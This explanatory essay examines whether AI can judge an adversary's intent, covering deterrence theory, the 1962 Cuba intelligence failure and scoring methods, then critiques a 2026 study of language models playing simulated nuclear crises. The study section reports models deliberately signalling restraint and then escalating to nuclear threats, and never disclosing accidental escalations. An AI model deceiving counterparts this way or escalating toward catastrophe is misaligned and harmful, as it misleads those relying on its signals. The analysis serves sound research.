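# Can AI systems reliably judge an adversary's credibility and intent?

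## What does judging an adversary's intent and credibility involve?

Judging an adversary means estimating what a rival plans to do and whether it will carry out its threats and promises. Governments assign this work to diplomats, intelligence analysts and military planners because mistakes are dangerous. A state can stumble into war by dismissing a real threat as a bluff, or it can make needless concessions or strike first out of fear because it believed a bluff. In the past few years, researchers and governments have begun trying AI systems on the same task.

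The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which answer in text. Developers adjust a model's internal settings until it predicts well how a passage continues, then adjust them again so that its answers satisfy human raters or pass automatic checks. This training doesn't give the model access to a foreign leader's private plans. It relies on what people have written about leaders and crises, plus any documents a user supplies. Most models also generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A model can take four roles that bear on adversaries. As a player, it chooses moves in a simulated crisis or a game. As a forecaster, it gives the probability that a state will do something by a certain date. As an imitator of a particular leader, it lets officials try out a message before they send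 it. As an adviser, it reads reports and tells a human decision-maker what the other side probably wants. Skill in one role may not carry over to another. A player can win without an accurate picture of its opponent, but an adviser needs one to be useful and can do harm without it if people trust its advice too readily.

### Capability, intent, resolve and credibility

Suppose a large state, Arden, announces that it will go to war if its rival, Belmark, sends troops into a small country under Arden's protection. An analyst in Belmark has to judge how likely Arden is to carry out the threat.

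Part of the answer concerns capability, meaning what Arden is able to do. The analyst can count brigades and work out how fast they could reach the border. Intent is what Arden plans or wants to do, which satellite images can't show directly. Resolve is Arden's willingness to stand firm despite the harm it suffers. Its leaders may fully intend to fight and then lose the will to continue after the first thousand deaths. Credibility is how likely others think it is that Arden will carry out the threat. Because it depends on Belmark's opinion of Arden, it can differ from the facts, as when Belmark believes a bluff or dismisses a sincere warning.

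In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that military planners traditionally consider an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions. But deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening consequences, requires them to consider intentions too. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Threats to defend one's own soil tend to be credible without any effort, while threats to fight for somebody else's soil, like Arden's, take work to make credible.

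Schelling also noted that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and change their minds when the moment comes. The analyst in Belmark therefore has to judge both whether Arden means its threat now and whether it will carry it out when the time comes, two questions that are easy to confuse. Arden itself may not have settled the second. Schelling called a commitment "not so much a policy as a prediction", because no government can decide in advance what it will do in every contingency. He argued that in May 1950 nobody could confidently have guessed that the United States would fight for South Korea. One could only estimate what the president would decide, given his advisers and what else was happening in the world.

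### How a threat becomes believable

Schelling's remedy for a doubtful threat was to give up one's own way out. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an attacker who sees this must plan for a fight. The Western garrison in Berlin worked in a similar way. Its 7,000 American soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for the United States not to respond. If Arden stationed a brigade on the small country's border, Belmark would have to judge whether Arden could stay out of a war after losing a brigade, rather than whether it would choose to fight one on a neighbour's behalf. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that Schelling and others built much of their understanding of the Cold War on this idea of tying one's own hands.

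Moves of this kind are signals, statements or acts meant to show others what an actor will do. A signal is costly if a bluffer would find it expensive to send. James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two kinds of cost. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, such as voters' anger over a broken public vow. They sink costs when they pay up front whatever happens next, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev objected to treating mobilisation only as a sunk cost, because military moves also tie hands. Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types of cost, tested all four in experiments,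 and found that each could raise credibility when the costs were high.

The reasoning behind costly signals is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Say that Belmark's analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that Arden's threat is sincere. Arden then mobilises. The analyst thinks that a sincere state would mobilise with probability 0.9 and a bluffer with probability 0.6, because mobilising is fairly cheap and a bluffer wants to look serious. The probability that Arden is sincere and mobilises is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it is bluffing and mobilises is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Given that it has mobilised, the probability of sincerity is

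0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) = 0.39.

The tanks on the road have moved the estimate by nine points. Now let mobilisation be so costly that a bluffer would do it with probability only 0.1. The second product falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability of sincerity becomes

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79.

Arden has done exactly the same thing in both cases. The difference lies wholly in how often a bluffer would have done it too, and the analyst has to supply that number from a general understanding of Arden. The starting figure matters as much. An analyst who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.50 after the costly mobilisation. (In Fearon's model the bluffer's probability drops to zero and the signal settles the matter. He counted it as a puzzle that real bluffers do not always behave accordingly.)

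Outside the models, scholars disagree about how much leaders risk by sending the usual signals. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders whose own public punished them for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. If they are right, a public vow is weaker evidence than the theory of tied hands implies. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Todd Sechser reviewed a related argument by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain. She holds that American threats lost their force after the Cold War because drones, contractors and borrowed money had made war so cheap for the United States that threatening it no longer proved resolve. Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War, based on eleven cases, and 25% afterwards, based on eight. When Sechser reclassified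 three of the Cold War successes, the earlier rate fell to 27%. He drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that adversaries could judge quite accurately how little Washington was prepared to suffer from the care it took to avoid casualties.

### Does the past count?

The analyst in Belmark will probably want to know what Arden did last time. Schelling thought this mattered a great deal, and argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe it would react in another. On this view, if Arden abandoned a different ally five years ago, Belmark should consider its threat today less credible.

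Two later scholars attacked the idea. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people explain an adversary's behaviour in whichever way suits their fears. They attribute its firmness to character and its retreats to circumstances, so they do not conclude that it will retreat again. A state that retreats would then seldom acquire a reputation for weakness among its enemies. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders assessed threats in crises such as those of the 1930s and those over Berlin. He concluded that they looked at the adversary's current power and interests to judge whether it could carry out its threat without unacceptable losses and whether it cared enough to do so.

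Defenders of reputation reply that studying only crises is misleading, because a state with a reputation for firmness may face fewer challenges to begin with, and a study of crises leaves out the challenges that never happened. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo examined when disputes start in a 2015 article, and found that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Others, including Danielle Lupton, hold that reputations attach to individual leaders as well as to countries. The findings conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests, since past conduct may shape who gets challenged while power and interests dominate once the crisis is on. But there is no agreed rule for how much the abandoned ally should weigh when assigning a probability to Arden's threat. This is a problem for a human analyst and also for a language model, whose training text contains both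 sides of the argument.

### Misperception and the missiles in Cuba

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes how real decision-makers fall short of the analyst's cool reasoning from evidence to estimate. They fit new information to what they already believe. They also know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that the other side knows it too. Jervis called the result the spiral model. Suppose Arden puts a brigade on the border to protect its ally. Belmark sees preparations for an attack and sends reinforcements. Arden, which never meant to attack, can think of no innocent reason for the reinforcements and sends a second brigade. Each side now has better evidence that the other is hostile, partly because of its own actions. Threats make a spiral worse, but reassurance makes matters worse if the other side really is an aggressor,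 so the right policy depends on the other side's intent, which is uncertain.

The fault can also lie in the transmission. Schelling described how China tried in 1950 to warn the United States that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea. The Americans either did not receive the warning, did not understand it or did not believe it, and Schelling thought it hard to say whether the sender or the receiver was to blame.

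The best-documented American failure to read an adversary's intent came twelve years later. In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were bringing large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Soviet aims, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that the arms were meant to defend Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that the Soviets would gain a considerable military advantage by installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the island, but wrote that this "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show far more willingness to take risks than Moscow had displayed. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. An introduction to CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the judgement among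 the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of US intelligence.

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article that was secret at the time. He did not dispute that his office had reached the wrong conclusion, but he denied that it had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, out of more than a thousand from observers in Cuba, that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made the analysts reconsider, but none of these had arrived by 19 September. Lacking direct evidence, the analysts had reasoned from Soviet caution in earlier crises and from the American public's anger over Cuba, which they assumed Moscow knew about. The whole pattern of Soviet foreign policy suggested to them that Moscow would not run so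 great a risk, "and in Cuba of all places". Kent wrote that they "missed the Soviet decision" because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

Kent also held that those few reports would not and should not have reversed the estimate even if they had come in time. Bayes' rule shows how a careful analyst can reach that view. An analyst might put the chance of missiles at 1 in 100, then receive a report that is nine times as likely to appear if the missiles are there as if they are not. The probability rises to only about 8%. Whether the analyst is right to remain doubtful depends on whether 1 in 100 was a reasonable initial estimate.

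Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, thought the analysts' starting point was wrong. They assumed that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Castro, and nothing in Kent's account suggests that anyone tested this assumption. They also missed that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could reason that the missiles, once operational, would by their presence stop the United States from acting. The Soviet decision-maker they imagined was, in Smith's words, "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

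This error is called mirror-imaging, or projection, and it means assuming that an adversary reasons and values things as oneself does. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA book on errors of judgement, Richards Heuer (1999) explained that analysts who do not know how a foreign government thinks fill the gap with what Washington would do in its place. In 1977, for example, many American officials dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because they reasoned that South Africa had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but advised against putting much confidence in the result.

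Mirror-imaging explains only part of the 1962 error, much of which came from assuming that the Soviets would keep behaving as they had. Kent called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of the trade, and was irritated by critics who presented this to him as news. Yet in the same article he guessed that Moscow had seen American resolve soften after the failed invasion of Cuba and the building of the Berlin Wall. According to Smith, who drew on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared losing Cuba to an invasion. Kent therefore seems to have misjudged the Soviets' motives even after he knew exactly what they had done.

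He had little faith in role-playing the enemy as a remedy. He recalled that one intelligence service set up a mock Kremlin staff, including real former Communists, which soon produced faultless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems that no actual Soviet leader "would have given the time of day". Heuer was more favourable to role-playing. He valued it for shaking analysts out of habitual patterns of thought, though he did not expect it to yield right answers. Much the same disagreement applies to a language model that imitates a foreign leader. Such a model may well give officials ideas they would not otherwise have had, but it may equally give them answers that fit the leader's ideology and that the actual leader would dismiss.

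### What "reliable" means

One wrong call does not prove an assessor unreliable. Events that an assessor gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and Kent claimed that his colleagues had been right in hundreds of other cases. Testing reliability therefore means checking many judgements against standards, of which five matter here.

Accuracy is how often the judgement proves correct. Absence of systematic bias means that the errors do not all go in the same direction. If Belmark's analyst is right about seven threats in ten, but every error mistakes a bluff for a real threat, the analyst will push Belmark towards needless concessions or arming, and a policymaker who knows only the 70% figure cannot correct for the bias. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The common failure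 is overconfidence, which is stating more certainty than one's record of accuracy supports. Stability means that the same evidence yields the same judgement when someone rewords or repeats the question. The fifth standard is the rate of severe misses, which are errors that lead to catastrophe, such as dismissing a sincere nuclear threat as a bluff.

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, and each wrong one scores 0.95², or 0.9025. The average is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. A second forecaster is right just as often but always claims to be 70% sure.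 This forecaster scores 0.09 for each correct answer and 0.49 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.21. Both have the same knowledge, so the difference between their averages is due entirely to the first forecaster's overconfidence. Someone who answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25, which is also better than the first forecaster's score.

The Brier score can reward forecasts that give no useful warning of rare disasters. Suppose two of a hundred border crises end in invasion. A forecaster who says "2%" every time is perfectly calibrated over the whole set and scores about 0.02, which looks excellent, but has given no useful warning of either invasion. This is the reason to count severe misses separately. That count means little without the number of false alarms, because anyone can avoid missing a war by constantly predicting one. Kent described the temptation to list the worst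 things an adversary could do and forecast them all. He thought readers of such estimates would either stop listening or take fright and do something foolish.

### Why intent is hard to score

Each of these measures compares a judgement with what turned out to be true. Someone can eventually look up the population of a city or the result of an election, but an adversary's intent is harder to verify.

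An adversary's intent is hidden, and it can stay hidden for decades. One of the successes on Chamberlain's list was a nuclear threat that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made against China in May 1953 to end the Korean War. Sechser pointed out that there is no evidence the threat ever reached Chinese officials, and that China conceded nothing it had not already agreed to. If historians with access to archives cannot agree on whether a threat arrived, they can hardly provide a reliable answer on whether it was sincere, against which other judgments could be checked.

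Intent also changes. Kent separated facts that somebody knows, such as how many bombers the Soviets had, from matters that nobody knows because no one has decided them yet. He suggested asking a man what he plans to do with next year's holiday, then asking him again in a year. An analyst who correctly reports a leader's intention in March may look wrong by September.

Intent also responds to the assessor's own actions. Schelling stressed that deterrence is an attempt to influence the enemy's intentions as well as to estimate them. Suppose that the analyst in Belmark judges Arden's threat to be sincere, so Belmark keeps its troops at home and nothing happens. Nothing would have happened if Arden had been bluffing either, so the peace doesn't show whether the analyst was right. The judgements that governments act on are therefore often impossible to score.

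Researchers have two main ways around the difficulty. They can build a game in which they know the opponent's real strategy, because they wrote it or recorded it, and check a model's reading against that. They then know the correct answer exactly, but the opponent is artificial and the stakes are not real. Or they can score forecasts of visible acts, such as whether troops will cross a given border before 1 June, instead of judgments of intent. These forecasts concern real events and can be compared with human forecasts on the same questions. But a forecaster can be right about the act and wrong about the motive. An analyst who expected Belmark's troops to stay at home because they were short of fuel would score as well as one who knew that Belmark was afraid of Arden.

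## How well did AI models read each other in simulated nuclear crises?

In a simulated crisis, researchers can check one player's reading of another turn by turn, because they have a record of what each side privately planned, announced and did. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models lead two hostile nuclear powers and predict each other's next move every turn. In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the study, Payne (2026) explained that he wanted to know how far the models would trust their enemy and how well they could gauge it. Their forecasts were usually fairly close, but some of the worst errors came just before a nuclear escalation that decided the game.

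The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns and, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. The results describe these models, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was already dated, because its successor came out before the other two models. By March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash on real events.

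### How the game worked

Payne based his two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. The prompts described President Alpha as young, cautious and afraid of looking weak, and Premier Beta as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. Each game put the two into a crisis, such as a race for rare minerals or a test of an alliance.

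On each turn, a model first reflected on the situation. It gave its opponent two credibility ratings, one for whether recent actions had matched the opponent's signals and one for whether the opponent followed through on its larger threats and aims. Payne called the second rating "resolve", which here means something slightly different from willingness to bear costs. The model also rated its own forecasting skill. It then predicted the opponent's exact move with high, medium or low confidence. Finally, it publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time.

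The moves came from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the lines held before the crisis. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, starting with an announcement that their use was under consideration. Payne gave each action a number, but the models received only the verbal descriptions. Surrender was −95, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1000.

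The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. To add some of the confusion of a real crisis, Payne included accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

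Each model also received a record of its opponent's last five turns, which listed each signal next to the action that went with it. The record marked where the two matched and where the action escalated far beyond the signal, so the model had less to work out when judging credibility. The worst surprises stayed in a separate note for longer than five turns.

The timing of signals may limit what the study can show about threats. Payne's description of a turn says that a signal reached the opponent only on the following turn, together with the action, but elsewhere he describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first description is right, models never had to decide whether to believe a new announcement about the opponent's coming move. They had to predict that move from past actions, past signals and any standing threats.

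### Close on average

Payne measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance in ladder points between the action a model forecast and the action its opponent took. He also reported bias, meaning how far forecasts were too low or too high on average. A severe underestimate was a forecast at least 200 points below the opponent's action.

| Model | Forecasts (approx.) | Mean absolute error | Average bias | Within 50 points | Severe underestimates |
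|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 180 | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Claude judged its opponents most accurately and showed almost no bias. GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate but expected its opponents to be milder than they were. Gemini expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were, yet it severely underestimated their aggression more often than Claude did.

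Severe underestimates matter most in a crisis, and even a low rate per turn adds up. The games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average. If each of GPT-5.2's forecasts had an independent 11% chance of being a severe underestimate, it would make at least one in about 72% of 11-turn games (1 − 0.89^11). At Claude's rate of 6%, the figure would be 49%. The errors were probably not independent, because a model that overlooks a change in its opponent may be badly wrong for several turns in a row, which would concentrate the errors in fewer games. Even so, a model that forecasts correctly on most turns can easily make a severe underestimate before the crisis ends.

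GPT-5.2's 11% rate of severe underestimates probably makes its forecasting look better than it was. In one game it played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a first nuclear warning, at 125 points. In that game, a side could act 200 points above a forecast only if the forecast was close to total surrender. The game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts. If all of its roughly 31 severe underestimates came from the other 200, the rate in those games was about 15%.

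The ladder also makes the averages hard to interpret, because its rungs are unevenly spaced. Most conventional rungs are 10 points apart, while neighbouring nuclear rungs are 50 to 150 points apart, so a forecast that misses by one rung can be off by 10 points or by 150. Payne counted a forecast as exact if it came within 50 points. A forecast of artillery exchanges (60) would therefore be "exact" whether the opponent imposed only limited sanctions (20) or ordered general mobilisation for all-out war (100). The numbers also don't always rise with the violence. Several tactical nuclear strikes count as 725, for example, while a threat against cities counts as 850.

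Payne doesn't compare the models' accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. If an opponent launched a major conventional assault (80) ten turns in a row and then threatened its enemy's cities (850), the rule would make ten forecasts, starting on the second turn. Nine would be perfect and one would be off by 770, for a mean error of 77 points. That is lower than Claude's 85, yet the rule would miss the only event that mattered. Real games were less regular, so the rule might have done worse in them. But without the comparison, we can't tell whether Claude's score reflects insight into its opponents or mostly an assumption that they would keep doing the same thing.

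The ranking of the three models is uncertain too. Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence, and each model filled only 14 of the 42 seats. Ten of Gemini's seats were in games with deadlines, where opponents were harder to predict, compared with six of Claude's. This difference may explain some of Gemini's larger error.

### Whom the models trusted

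With the record in front of them, the models generally trusted more reliable players more than unreliable ones. Claude's actions stayed within 50 points of its signals on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75%, and Gemini's on 50%. When rating only whether a player matched its words with deeds, opponents judged Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about half the time and Gemini 21% of the time.

However, Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. Below 200 points, 84% of its actions matched its signals. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled, and above 500 points 60% did. On the last turn of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened its opponent's cities, which was 675 points higher. At least some of this was deliberate. Payne quotes a passage in which Claude reasoned that its opponent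 probably expected restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit that mistake. He wrote that Claude's rivals were usually one step behind in catching on. GPT-5.2 once remarked that Claude would skip levels of escalation whenever it suited, but it still lost every open-ended game against Claude.

The opponents' task was harder than these percentages suggest. Payne appears to have sorted them by how aggressive Claude's action turned out to be, which an opponent could not know beforehand. Claude exceeded its signal on only 18% of all turns, so a record of the last five turns would often have shown no broken promises. To see the danger, an opponent had to work out that Claude would stop being honest when the stakes rose, and a short record from the calm part of the game contained little evidence of that.

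It is also unclear what "credible" should mean for such a player. A state that always does at least what it threatens makes very credible threats, but Claude's rivals could not rely on its implied promise to do no more. A single credibility rating combines these two kinds of reliability, which an adviser would want to report separately.

In open-ended games, which had no deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint and lost all four games against the other models. Payne argues that it had earned the wrong kind of credibility, because opponents trusted it not to fight back and so kept pushing. He cites its ratings for resolve, which were the highest of any model, with 51% of assessments calling it highly credible. But that figure covers the whole tournament. A later table gives GPT-5.2 43% in the open-ended games, slightly below Claude's 46%, and 67% in the games with deadlines, where it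 had begun to carry out its threats. In one open-ended game, Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer whose credibility had been destroyed. GPT-5.2's restraint may well have invited attack, but the ratings do not show that its opponents found it unusually trustworthy at the time.

His related claim that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict is supported by even less evidence. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and fought to a decisive end in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other but went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

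### Threats that rarely made anyone step back

According to King's College London, at least one side in every game signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, which take the form "if you do this, I will do that". On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated in 77 cases (27%) and otherwise stayed at the same level or escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34. Their success rates were almost the same (27% and 29%), even though Claude had the stronger record of acting on its warnings.

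The 27% figure is a poor guide to whether opponents believed the threats. A conditional threat often aims to stop the other side from doing something new. If Alpha threatens to answer any nuclear strike and Beta continues a conventional war, the threat may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure because Beta has not stepped down. Payne also doesn't compare the figure with turns on which nobody made a threat, so 27% could be higher or lower than the rate without threats. And a player could believe a threat but still refuse to yield, because yielding cost territory.

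The figures for actual nuclear escalation are low too, though they differ slightly. Payne wrote in his essay that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In the study, 25% is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including warnings, and the rate for actions at 450 points or above appears as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in the tournament. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting lines, which happened 45 times. The forecasters therefore never faced an opponent that was ready to concede something, and the study cannot show whether they would have recognised one. A human leader might well be ready to make concessions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, caution that games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people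 behave in a crisis.

### Forecasting restraint just before an attack

The worst misreadings Payne describes involve GPT-5.2 in games with deadlines. It seldom reached the level of a nuclear strike without a deadline, but with one it reached 450 points or more in every game and won six out of eight.

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. Claude also wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion (250 points). GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850 points) and won.

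In the race for minerals, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled for five turns, choosing a major conventional assault each time. Claude forecast another such assault (80) for the fifteenth and last turn. But GPT-5.2 was behind, and it reasoned privately that it would have no later turn in which to recover. It used a tactical nuclear weapon (450) and won.

Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 in two further games. In one, both sides had read in the prompt that defeat meant the destruction of their political system. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's far greater arsenal, avoid nuclear weapons and choose all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes on military targets (725). In the other game, each side had reports that the enemy was preparing a first strike. Gemini observed that GPT-5.2 often raised false alarms and that this might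 conceal a real attack, then forecast a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final warning with preparations for a strategic strike (950).

A model can name a danger and then forecast something milder without contradicting itself. If it may forecast only one action, it should normally choose the most likely one, even if it gives a catastrophe a 30% chance. The game did not collect probabilities, so nobody can tell whether Claude considered a threat against its cities very unlikely or almost as likely as not, which a government would need to know.

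Still, these forecasts relied heavily on GPT-5.2's past behavior even though its situation had changed. The CIA analysts who expected no missiles in Cuba had similarly put too much weight on earlier Soviet caution. In the mineral game, the models would have done better to follow Daryl Press's argument that leaders should look to an adversary's current power and interests. Both sides had the same deadline in their prompts, and a player that is losing on the final turn gains nothing by holding back.

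Payne attributes the change in GPT-5.2 to the deadlines, but his games do not isolate their effect. The open-ended games concerned a test of an alliance and shifts in global power. The games with deadlines used four other scenarios, and two of their prompts also discussed the use of nuclear weapons. One described decisive nuclear action as necessary for success. The other mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons and added that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The game in which GPT-5.2 chose 950 ended on turn 5 of a possible 15, well before the deadline.

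Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the scenario, but he argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the scenarios' content to explain the shift. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. These would be good evidence for his view, but his list of open-ended games includes no such round. The best support comes from the mineral game, where GPT-5.2 gave the lack of another turn as its reason. King's College London concludes more cautiously that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. The aims in the prompt may also matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report that their AI players avoided nuclear war until one side received an explicit objective.

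### Which attacks did the models choose?

The models reached full strategic nuclear war, at 1000 points, three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, in the two games in which Gemini had misjudged GPT-5.2. In those games, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950 points, and the game raised those choices by three rungs and one rung, respectively.

A fair test of how well Gemini read GPT-5.2's intent must compare its forecasts with what GPT-5.2 chose, not with what happened. Gemini's forecast of 100 was 625 points below GPT-5.2's choice and 900 below the result. Its forecast of 350 was 600 below the choice and 650 below the result. Gemini was badly wrong both times, but GPT-5.2 had not decided to destroy Gemini's cities, so there was no such decision for Gemini to detect.

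Payne explains the accidents in his main text, but some of his notes record GPT-5.2 as having chosen 1000. He also says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint when it attacked on turn 19. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had signalled a nuclear threat and then stuck to conventional operations. But on turn 19 it truthfully signalled 725, the action it chose. If signals arrived a turn late, Gemini had to make its forecast without seeing that one.

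Accidents may also distort the general figures. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the accidents could only push actions upward and that Payne's totals count the results as model behaviour. There were 46 accidents, and Payne's percentages imply that the three models exceeded their signals by 50 points or more about 105 times. If he used the level after the accident throughout, as he did for turn 19, then up to 46 of those 105 apparent deceptions were accidents. Accidents could also explain some of the severe underestimates, since an accident of three rungs turns a limited nuclear strike at 450 into an action at 850, which no forecaster could have predicted from the opponent's intentions.

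No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Opponents treated these escalations as evidence of character. Payne regards this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character when circumstances caused it. This interpretation has some merit, but an opponent that has heard no explanation has some reason to assume that a nuclear escalation was deliberate. Failing to disclose that an escalation was unintended seems at least as serious an error as misreading it.

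### Projection, and descriptions from the prompt

Payne also found signs of projection, or mirror-imaging. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going beyond its stated intentions and concluded that Claude could not judge or control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2, which favoured consistency and restraint, could not conceive of an opponent doing this on purpose. But GPT-5.2 was answering a prompt about how well its opponent understood its own abilities, which invites an answer about competence. GPT-5.2 also remarked that Claude skipped rungs when it suited, so it could see the behaviour as a choice.

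The average errors partly fit projection, because GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in open-ended games and its forecasts overestimated its opponents' restraint. But slow learning about aggressive opponents would produce the same bias. A better test would compare each forecast with the forecaster's own move on that turn. If GPT-5.2's forecasts followed its own choices more closely than its opponent's record, projection would be the likelier explanation. Payne recorded both the forecasts and the moves, so this comparison should be possible.

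Some of the judgements that he calls perceptive may have come straight from the prompts. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2, playing Alpha's leader, described Gemini, playing Premier Beta, as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The game's intelligence briefing for Alpha's leader describes Premier Beta in nearly the same words, and GPT-5.2 cited its opponent's "leadership profile" as the source. Gemini's remarks about cultivating an unpredictable image also echo the description of Premier Beta, and Claude made much the same remarks when it played that role.

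Payne replies to this kind of criticism that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good reason to think the profiles did not determine how the models acted. It gives weaker support to the claim that the models worked out one another's character, because a model can repeat a description from its instructions without learning anything from its opponent's moves.

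### Self-criticism and confidence

The models also commented on their own weaknesses, but this had little visible effect on how they played. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, yet it threatened the other side's cities on the same turn. In an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it recognised uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions. Payne considers that diagnosis accurate, but GPT-5.2 did not change its approach after making it.

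The models made these comments because the prompts asked for a self-assessment on every turn. A language model can write sensible remarks about the dangers of overconfidence without basing its next decision on them. Payne passed each reflection word for word to the later stages of the turn, so it could have influenced the model's choice. To find out whether it did, he would have had to run matching games without the reflection stage, or with altered reflections, and compare the moves.

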